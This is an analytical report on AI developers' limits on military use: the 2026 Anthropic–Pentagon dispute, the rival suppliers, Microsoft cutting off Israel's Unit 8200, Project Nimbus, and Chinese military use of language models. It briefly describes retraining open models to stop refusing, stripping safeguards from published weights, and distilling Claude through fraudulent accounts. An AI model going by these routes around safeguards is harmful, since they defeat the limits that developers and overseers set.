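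On 2 March OpenAI and the Department amended the contract to prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI therefore lost some potential business, at least for a time, with the NSA, which was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos by April.

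The amendment addressed one of Amodei's main objections. He had told CBS that the government could buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI, and that this "actually isn't illegal". If he was right about the law, the Department gave OpenAI an exception to "all lawful purposes" on the same day that Michael wrote his memo against Anthropic. The Department may not have seen this as a concession, because it told OpenAI that it already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. The words "intentional" and "deliberate" also could still allow what intelligence agencies call incidental collection, which Warren raised in her letter.

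Public pressure improved the surveillance terms in three days, but it seems not to have affected the limit on lethal use. OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and consumer hardware, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Losing a senior executive hurts OpenAI, but she worked on hardware, so her departure probably did little to slow its work on language models. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works part-time at OpenAI, was among those who stayed and argued about the issue. He said the company was "not looking for loopholes", but conceded that "the devil is in the details".

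Employees in the industry also organised, through the April letter at Google and the court brief against the penalties on Anthropic. These efforts embarrassed the companies, but OpenAI kept its contract and Google signed one. There are no public figures on how many candidates turned down a job at OpenAI over the agreement, but such refusals could have hurt the company more than any resignation.

In return, OpenAI gained its first classified work and a place in a working group where the Department planned to discuss AI policy with the leading developers. OpenAI asked the Department to offer every developer the same terms, but this would have helped Anthropic only if Anthropic had been willing to accept the weapons clause.

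### The other suppliers on classified networks

The Department had an alternative to Claude before OpenAI became one. Axios reported on 23 February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, had agreed to let the Department use its Grok models in classified systems, as Warren's letter records. Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum the next day, so he already had some kind of replacement by then.

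On 1 May, the War Department announced agreements with a wider group of suppliers for its secret and top-secret networks, which it calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. The press release that morning named seven companies, and the Department added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

| Supplier | Date in 2026 | What it offers | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | 23 February, then 1 May | Grok models | "Lawful operational use"; contract unpublished |
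| OpenAI | 27 February, then 1 May | GPT models | "All lawful purposes", with the published clauses |
| Google | Late April, then 1 May | Gemini models | Any lawful purpose, as reported |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | 1 May | Mainly cloud computing, with some models | "Lawful operational use"; contracts unpublished |
| Nvidia | 1 May | Open Nemotron models | "Lawful operational use"; contract unpublished |
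| Reflection | 1 May | Open models, none released by May | "Lawful operational use"; contract unpublished |

Only three of the eight companies on the Department's list, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, offered leading proprietary language models that could replace Claude directly. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether all eight were yet authorised to run their products on the classified networks.

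Reflection is the strangest of these suppliers because it had not released a model. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries Reuters reporting, says that one of Reflection's backers is 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Warren asked Hegseth whether anyone in the Department had been in contact with Trump Jr. about the award, though her question is not evidence that anyone had.

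Nvidia and Reflection offer open models. Customers can inspect and modify such models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that this makes them more secure. Customers can also retrain an open model to stop refusing requests. The developer can still write a limit into the licence, but it has no safety stack to enforce it. If open models become good enough for military work, the Department will have a way around technical limits as well as contractual ones.

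TechSpot reports that several of the companies said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It is unknown whether their contracts prohibit these uses. Warren asked for the full text of all eight contracts by 20 July, and asked whether the Department had offered any of the companies terms that it had refused Anthropic. The answer would be the best evidence of whether Anthropic lost the work because of the limits themselves or because of its relationship with the Department.

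The agreements also put pressure on Anthropic. Valinsky (2026) observed in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that signing so many competitors could give the administration leverage, and Warren cited a New York Times report that defence officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Republic World reports that, according to newer AI companies, the Department had also cut the time needed to bring them onto secret and top-secret networks from at least 18 months to less than three. Anthropic's long vetting had kept competitors away from its classified work, but most of that protection was now gone.

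### How far the new suppliers had replaced Claude

Hegseth allowed six months, until late August, for the Department to move off Anthropic's products, but the move took longer. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

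Michael had said that Palantir's Maven Smart System had switched from Claude "months ago". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to several people familiar with the work, Claude was still running inside Maven the week before the Department's statement and the military was using it in operations against Iran. Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, and some of the sources were contractors who may have preferred Claude. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions to other models but some teams kept using Claude.

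The Department's position in November was less absolute than its October statement. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His answer does not rule out other uses, perhaps including cyber defence with Mythos.

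The new models reached ordinary users even later. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, six months after OpenAI's agreement, and only for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Department had planned to put Claude there as well.

Evidence on which models work better is mixed. In the spring, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Both reports may be accurate, because models improved a good deal between them. One official told DefenseScoop that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the government platform, which did not let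 him build agents or connect the model to his email, so his comparison is weak evidence about which developer has the better model.

Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed these models "are not just plug and play". A supplier whose model is deeply built into military systems can therefore expect several months of continued use after it refuses a demand. Those months did not change the result for Anthropic. No other supplier is likely to get as much time, because Michael now considers it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the Department can shift work between models it already runs.

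### An illustration with two suppliers

Anthropic's refusal might have been more effective if OpenAI had joined it. The Decoder argues that the Pentagon would have had far fewer options if OpenAI and Google had held to the same limits as Anthropic, and that OpenAI weakened the whole industry's position by signing alone. An example with invented numbers shows when a developer would have reason to hold out with its rivals.

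Suppose two equally good suppliers, A and B, both limit military use, and a government offers a contract worth 10. If both keep their limits or both drop them, the government splits the contract between them, 5 each. If only one drops its limits, it wins all 10. Dropping the limits reduces a supplier's payoff by *c*, which covers the staff and users it loses and the value it places on the limits. Each cell shows A's payoff and then B's.

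| | B keeps its limits | B drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its limits** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 − *c* |
| **A drops its limits** | 10 − *c*, 0 | 5 − *c*, 5 − *c* |

If B keeps its limits, A gains by dropping its own when 10 − *c* is more than 5, that is, when *c* is below 5. If B drops its limits, A gains by dropping its own when 5 − *c* is more than 0, which is also when *c* is below 5. So when *c* is below 5, each supplier does better by dropping its limits, whatever the other does. If *c* is 2, both drop them and the government gets unrestricted models, while each supplier gets 3 instead of the 5 it would have had if both had kept their limits.

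When *c* is above 5, both suppliers keep their limits. If *c* is 6, for example, a supplier that drops its limits gets 4 instead of 5 when its rival keeps them, and −1 instead of 0 when its rival drops them too.

If the government also imposes a penalty, *d*, on a supplier that refuses alone, as it did with Anthropic's designation, the lone refuser's payoff falls from 0 to −*d*. With *c* at 6 and *d* at 4, there are two stable outcomes. If both suppliers hold out, each gets 5, more than the 4 it would get by giving way alone. If both give way, each gets −1, more than the −4 it would get by holding out alone. Both would prefer to hold out together, but a supplier that expects its rival to give way does better by giving way too.

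Even a modest doubt about B can lead A to give way. Suppose A thinks B will give way with probability *p*. A can then expect 5 − 9*p* from holding out and 4 − 5*p* from giving way, so it should hold out only if *p* is below one quarter. Without the penalty, A would hold out whatever it expected B to do. The threat of a penalty can therefore change a supplier's decision even if the government never carries it out.

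This helps to explain why Anthropic could rely so little on Altman's public support for its position in February. He could withdraw that support without losing anything, and xAI had already agreed to supply Grok. Anthropic could not reasonably have estimated the chance that a rival would give way at less than one quarter. A binding agreement among the developers might have reassured them, but competitors who jointly refuse a customer could face antitrust claims.

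OpenAI also had ways to reduce its own *c*. It could cite its classifiers, the cloud restriction and the amendments of 2 March to tell employees and users that it had kept its limits. Whether these measures were for show or a sensible compromise, they made the contract easier to accept.

Unlike the suppliers in the example, the real ones differed in quality and decided at different times, and none could have done all the Department's work alone. Within the example, adding suppliers makes restraint harder to sustain. If eight equal suppliers all keep their limits, each gets 1.25, while one that drops its limits could win 10 − *c*. Dropping them is then worthwhile whenever *c* is below 8.75, compared with 5 when there are only two suppliers. The Department says it wants many suppliers so that it never depends on one model. That is a good reason, but the policy also increases what each developer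 can gain by dropping a limit that the others keep.

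## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: a supplier cuts off a foreign military customer

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, after finding evidence to support reports that the unit was storing the phone calls of a whole population. Microsoft was responding to something a foreign military customer had apparently already done, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI argued with their own government about what it might do with their models in future.

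Microsoft enforced a rule against mass surveillance of civilians, not against lethal use. The case is relevant to lethal use because Israeli intelligence sources told reporters that the army used the stored calls to plan airstrikes.

### What Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing intercepted calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The three outlets interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

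Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. With Azure, it could store the calls of millions of people, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of other army units also bought Microsoft's cloud services, so the documents do not show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

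Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. The leaked documents describe a meeting in late 2021 at which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the partnership with Unit 8200 "critical". Microsoft answered that Nadella attended for ten minutes and that the company never knew the unit was using its services to surveil civilians. An intelligence source said Microsoft's Israeli staff could easily have guessed, because the unit told them its servers were full and the files were audio. Both accounts could be true if the local staff did not pass their suspicions on to headquarters.

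Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine and its partners that the army had used the stored calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. The Associated Press separately reported that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked the results against its own AI targeting systems (Manila Bulletin, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). Some sources said the surveillance had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

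These claims about airstrikes come from unnamed people, and nobody has publicly traced a particular strike to a particular recording. The army's denial is also unconvincing, because it said Microsoft had never worked with the army on storing or processing data, while Microsoft had already said publicly that it sold the ministry Azure cloud services.

Anthropic's two limits would probably have allowed all of this, because they protected only Americans from surveillance and did not bar AI from recommending targets. Microsoft's surveillance rule is broader because it covers civilians in every country.

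### The review and the decision

In May 2025, before it cut off any services, Microsoft announced that an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. It also said its terms forbid using its cloud and AI services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations", or in any way that affects individuals and "is prohibited by law". These terms rule out most uses in an attack if the reference to law applies only to the second part, but allow any lawful attack if it applies to both. Microsoft did not have to decide which reading was right, because it acted under the surveillance rule.

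After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not look at the ministry's data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that this evidence supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith said Microsoft had therefore decided to "cease and disable" specified subscriptions. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information Microsoft "could not access". The company later said more directly that some of the ministry's use "violated our terms of service", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International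 law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*.

Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft had the technical means to enforce its restriction, because a cloud company can switch off an account. But it knew almost as little as Anthropic about what its customer was doing. It acted only after employees and intelligence officers talked to journalists, and a supplier cannot count on that, especially when the work is on a classified network.

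Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, states that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud and AI services, including translation, and helps defend Israel's networks. The ministry signed a software licensing deal worth about $125 million in 2024, according to a Middle East Eye report relayed by the Indian newspaper Madhyamam (2026). Microsoft has never listed the services it disabled, an omission that Access Now's *Microsoft, come clean about your ties to the Israeli military* criticises. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether another unit could resume the same work under a different subscription.

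### What the decision cost Microsoft

Unit 8200 seems to have lost little. Berger (2025) reports in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had expected the move and backed up its data, and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF". The Israel Democracy Institute op-ed *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* argued instead that the decision had already affected signals intelligence. The officials had reason to play down the damage, and the op-ed had reason to stress it, since it called for decisive action against dependence on suppliers such as Microsoft.

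According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, the Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands, and the newspaper's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Nobody has publicly confirmed that the recordings arrived there, but Amazon was a ready substitute. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Izraelci nahráli na internet miliony fotografií. Chtějí tak sledovat Palestince*, leaked documents show that in early 2024 an army unit told Amazon it intended to upload a large catalogue of photographs of Palestinians and analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition tool.

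Microsoft lost sales. In 2023 it had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $500 million would be only $100 million a year, about the most that Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon could have paid, and Microsoft is a far larger company than Anthropic.

Microsoft also lost business beyond Unit 8200. By May 2026 Israeli defence units had reportedly moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of the year, and both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The cutoff probably sped up the move to Amazon and Google but did not start it, because the Israeli government had been encouraging public bodies to use both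 companies since 2021.

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, also left in May 2026, as did several managers responsible for governance. Globes links the departures to an investigation into whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft would not comment on that report, and its June summary does not mention the departures.

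Neither Israel nor the United States is known to have penalised Microsoft. Israel gave some of its business to other companies, as any dissatisfied customer might. In May 2026 the US Department of War cleared Microsoft to supply its classified networks, even though the company had cut off an ally's intelligence unit and filed a court brief in support of Anthropic.

The decision did not satisfy the employees who had campaigned for it. They wanted Microsoft to end all its contracts with the ministry, and disabling some subscriptions met only a small part of that demand. One engineer had interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May 2025, and Microsoft had fired two employees after protesters entered Smith's office that August. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (July 2026) reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support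 for Unit 8200 and had urged his colleagues to join the protest.

Some investors also thought Microsoft had done too little. In July 2025, sixty of them, together holding $80 million in shares, asked the company to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. In a shareholder proposal a year later, the social-justice group IPJC (2026) complained that the Guardian, rather than Microsoft's own checks, had discovered the misuse. These investors own a tiny part of Microsoft, and their proposals are not evidence that the affair affected its share price.

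Globes reports that Microsoft also feared legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, where the data was stored and privacy law is strict. Continuing to serve Unit 8200 could therefore have cost the company more than the sales it lost by stopping.

### How the Nimbus contract rules out a cutoff

Israel had foreseen this kind of dispute years earlier. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon that runs for an initial seven years. The contract is secret, but the Guardian obtained leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of it. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, +972 Magazine's account republished by The Wire, describes clauses that prohibit the two companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or they later change their policies. A company that suspended service would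 face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties.

According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, except that Israel's parliament writes the law and the suppliers are foreign companies.

Officials also worried that a foreign court might order the companies to hand over Israel's data and forbid them to tell anyone. The contract reportedly requires the companies to warn Israel in code, by paying it a sum based on the telephone prefix of the country that issued the order. They would pay 1,000 shekels for an American order (prefix 1) and 3,900 for an Italian one (prefix 39). If that signal would also break the court's order, the company must pay 100,000 shekels. According to the documents, this arrangement "might collide" with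 US law.

| | Microsoft and the Ministry of Defense | Nimbus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Whose usage rules apply | Microsoft's standard terms | Israel's contract overrides the suppliers' terms |
| If the supplier objects to a use | It can disable the service | It may not suspend service, and faces penalties if it does |
| Where the data is | Partly in the Netherlands and Ireland | In Israel, though most AI processing still happened abroad in 2025 |

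Each of these differences removes one way for someone outside Israel to interrupt the service. The government put its own terms above the suppliers' rules, set a penalty for suppliers that later changed their minds, and kept most of the data out of reach of European courts. It also chose two suppliers, so neither could threaten to leave it without service. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* reports that the contract also provides for arbitration of disputes.

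Google and Amazon have not published the contract or directly addressed the reported ban on suspending service. Google declined to discuss which demands it had accepted, but called it "false" to imply that it had been involved in anything illegal. It said it had been "very clear" about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern Nimbus. Amazon said it respects its customers' privacy, has no "visibility into their workloads" and has no process for evading its confidentiality obligations. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless", but said both suppliers are "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, wrote to both companies about their human rights promises and said neither gave a substantive answer.

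The ministry's reply fits the leaked terms better than Google's does. Google's statement could still be accurate if a special policy "governs" Nimbus. The Intercept reported in 2024 that Google and Israel had agreed on an "adjusted" set of policies, and quoted a Google lawyer warning that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" on terms that favoured the government.

Google's 2018 AI Principles were still in force when it signed in 2021. If the reported terms are accurate, Google gave up the contractual right to enforce those principles against this customer. Microsoft reportedly lost the tender partly because its rivals were willing to accept such conditions. Microsoft therefore lost business over its usage restriction in 2021, four years before enforcing it, and that loss may have been larger than any it suffered in 2025.

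A supplier under a contract of this kind could still cut off the customer, either by breaking the contract and paying the penalties or by obeying a court in its own country. But it would choose to break the contract only if continuing would harm it more than the penalties and the lost business combined. Employee protests alone would rarely do that much harm.

### Foreign customers and home governments

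A foreign customer can punish a supplier mainly by taking its own business elsewhere. Israel had no power to make American agencies stop using Windows or American banks worry about Azure. The US government, by contrast, could damage Anthropic's business well beyond its own military contracts, because a developer cannot easily escape the laws of the country where it has its headquarters.

Foreign customers have some influence over a supplier through its local staff. Some of the Microsoft engineers who worked with Unit 8200 were veterans of the unit, which one source said made the work "much easier". *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (The Decoder, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the review also examined whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military. Microsoft has since promised to re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances in certain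 countries. A clearance can prevent an employee from telling headquarters what a customer is doing, which makes a usage restriction even harder to enforce abroad than at home.

IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) praises Microsoft and Anthropic for acting on their principles, in contrast to Palantir. It treats the difference between the companies as a moral one, but Microsoft also had much less business at stake than Anthropic. Microsoft gave up part of one foreign account, and the customer still needed its desktop software. Anthropic risked its standing with every customer that did business with the US government.

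American suppliers may lose more business if other governments follow Israel's reasoning. Berger warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if cutoffs become common. Israel has so far moved its work from one American company to two others, and the American industry as a whole has therefore lost little. An army with a capable domestic supplier would have less reason to accept an American one.

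Smith wrote that Microsoft applies its ban on mass surveillance "in every country around the world". A similar programme run by the US government would be the hardest test of that claim. Microsoft's agreement with the Department of War allows "lawful operational use", but the contract is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban applies to it.

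## Chinese developers and the argument from an arms race

The most common objection to a US developer that limits military use is that China's armed forces face no such limits. Google's leaders cited global competition over AI when they ended the company's weapons pledge in 2025. The argument runs as follows:

1. China's armed forces get their country's best models and can use them however they like.
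2. When a US developer forbids some uses, the US armed forces go without something that China has.
3. The difference matters in a war.
4. A US developer's restraint therefore helps China.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### What the Chinese military has asked for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. PLA units wanted software to support targeting, find American ships and submarines, and generate deepfakes. One request described a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, so many of the projects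 were probably trials.

By 2025, PLA units were asking for commercial language models by name. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The 2025 examples in the table come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The others come from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, reported in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

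| Date of request | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Running on a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, analysis of flight paths and images |
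| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building agents on a network with no internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |

Anthropic's two limits would have allowed the US military to do everything in the table, including the cyber work. The United States could therefore match most of China's known uses of language models without an "any lawful use" term.

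Other documents describe uses closer to the limit on lethal autonomy. McFaul and Bresnick found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Beihang University, which does military aviation research, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to target other drones and light aircraft. The PLA is also developing swarms that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on their own, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Anthropic's clause would bar Claude from directing such a swarm if no operator could intervene.

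### What tenders cannot prove

A tender shows what a military unit wanted to buy, but not whether anyone delivered the product, whether it worked, or whether soldiers use it. Patents are even weaker evidence, because an inventor can patent a system without building it. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found existed, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons in their collection.

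The number of tenders is also small. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) counted dozens of procurement documents that asked for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. The PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in that time, so even a hundred such documents would be about one in 45,000. But the public notices leave out classified work, which probably includes the most advanced weapons. China could be far ahead of what its tenders suggest, or many of its trials could have failed.

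Public evidence of military AI use is stronger for the United States, which reportedly used Claude in operations against Iran, than for China. This comparison probably understates China's progress, because American officials and contractors talk to reporters far more freely than Chinese ones.

PLA researchers also have doubts about using AI models for military purposes. Cheung and Lau describe a paper in which researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy concluded that DeepSeek's large R1 model was too big for small autonomous platforms. The smaller V3 would fit better, but it reasoned less well and sometimes produced "over-aggressive target assignments". Other Chinese evaluators reported unstable response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Amodei cited some of the same failures as his reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

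### Whether a Chinese developer can refuse

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation. Neither law clearly obliges a company to bid for an ordinary peacetime contract, so a Chinese developer may have some legal room to decline.

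A Chinese developer would probably be unwise to refuse military work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, says leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and are supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A developer that depends on this support could lose far more than a military contract by refusing. The US government can also compel companies, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed, but Anthropic was able to sue the government and win in one of two courts, which a Chinese company would have little hope of doing.

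Many Chinese suppliers seem to want the work anyway. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Probasco and her colleagues work, found that state-owned firms are still the PLA's leading AI suppliers but that newer companies play a substantial part. These companies often advertise that their technology has both civilian and military uses. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

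The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, the developer of GLM, several times. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

The PLA often does not need a developer's consent to use its models. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. Private contractors have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, and one of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company. If DeepSeek objected to military use, it could not stop these contractors by refusing a contract or cutting off a service.

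The drone maker DJI illustrates the same problem with hardware. It has said that it opposes military use of its products, and suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in 2022. McFaul and Bresnick nevertheless found procurement documents in which the PLA sought DJI drones.

The first premise, that the PLA can use Chinese models without limits, is therefore mostly right. It is less clear that the PLA gets the best ones. The models that the research laboratory wanted in May 2025, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, are fairly small, and a model that has to run on a drone or an isolated network is usually weaker than the best one in a data centre.

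### The Llama episode

In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, published a paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on an early version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, drew attention to the work that autumn. The security company Recorded Future (2025) later judged it very likely that the PLA had adapted models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones.

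Llama's terms prohibited military use, and Meta called any use by the PLA unauthorised. But Meta could not stop people in China from using copies they had already downloaded. In November 2024, a few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

Until then, the ban had restrained Lockheed Martin but not the PLA, because an American contractor has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and Meta can sue it in an American court. This one-sided effect is the clearest support for the arms-race argument.

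The harm came from combining a ban on military use with published weights. Meta gave the PLA access by publishing the model, and dropping the ban later did not remove that access. A developer that keeps its weights private can allow its own government to use the model while refusing everyone else. ChatBIT was a modest system, with 13 billion parameters and extra training on about 100,000 military dialogues, so it is weak evidence that Llama gave the PLA any real advantage.

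Developers can also copy a private model, though less completely, by training a smaller model on its answers, a common technique called distillation. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, despite Anthropic's ban on access from China. In its May 2026 request, the PLA named models from all three companies. If Anthropic's accusation is true, some of Claude's abilities may have reached the PLA through Chinese commercial models. Moonshot has denied a US government allegation that it built its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

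Military researchers have also used American models directly. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Researchers at a university with close ties to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for monitoring social media.

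These were old or small models, and distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities. Trevor Koverko of the data company Sapien told Reuters that distillation does not amount to "achieving independence from frontier AI", as quoted by MyJoyOnline. Dropping Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon would not have prevented any of these leaks.

### What the US military goes without

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would have almost no effect on a war with China. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare could matter, but the Department lost Claude for logistics, planning and intelligence because it chose to exclude Anthropic altogether. Anyone who thinks China gains when American soldiers lose a good model should object to that exclusion at least as much as to the ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

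The Department also found substitutes for Claude. Whether they are good enough depends partly on the gap between American and Chinese models. The chairmen of the two House committees wrote in their report that China can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. They cited an American developer, which reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

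That is still a lag of about five months in the area that most worries the chairmen. The better reason for concern is that Zhipu published its model, and anyone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen also want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress how small the gap is.

Suppose the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the best substitute supplier is two months behind the leading American developer. If the leading developer refuses a task, the US military can still do it with a model four months ahead of China's. The refusal would erase the whole lead only if every substitute were at least six months behind. In the summer of 2026 the substitutes were much closer than that, and by some accounts ahead.

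How quickly armed forces adopt a model may matter more than its quality. The Department's move away from Claude took about seven months, longer than the lag the chairmen discuss, and its staff spent that time replacing a system that already worked. Probasco and colleagues warn that even if the US leads in models, its military will not necessarily lead in using them.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a related problem in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions.

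Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. That team's AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The variable *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

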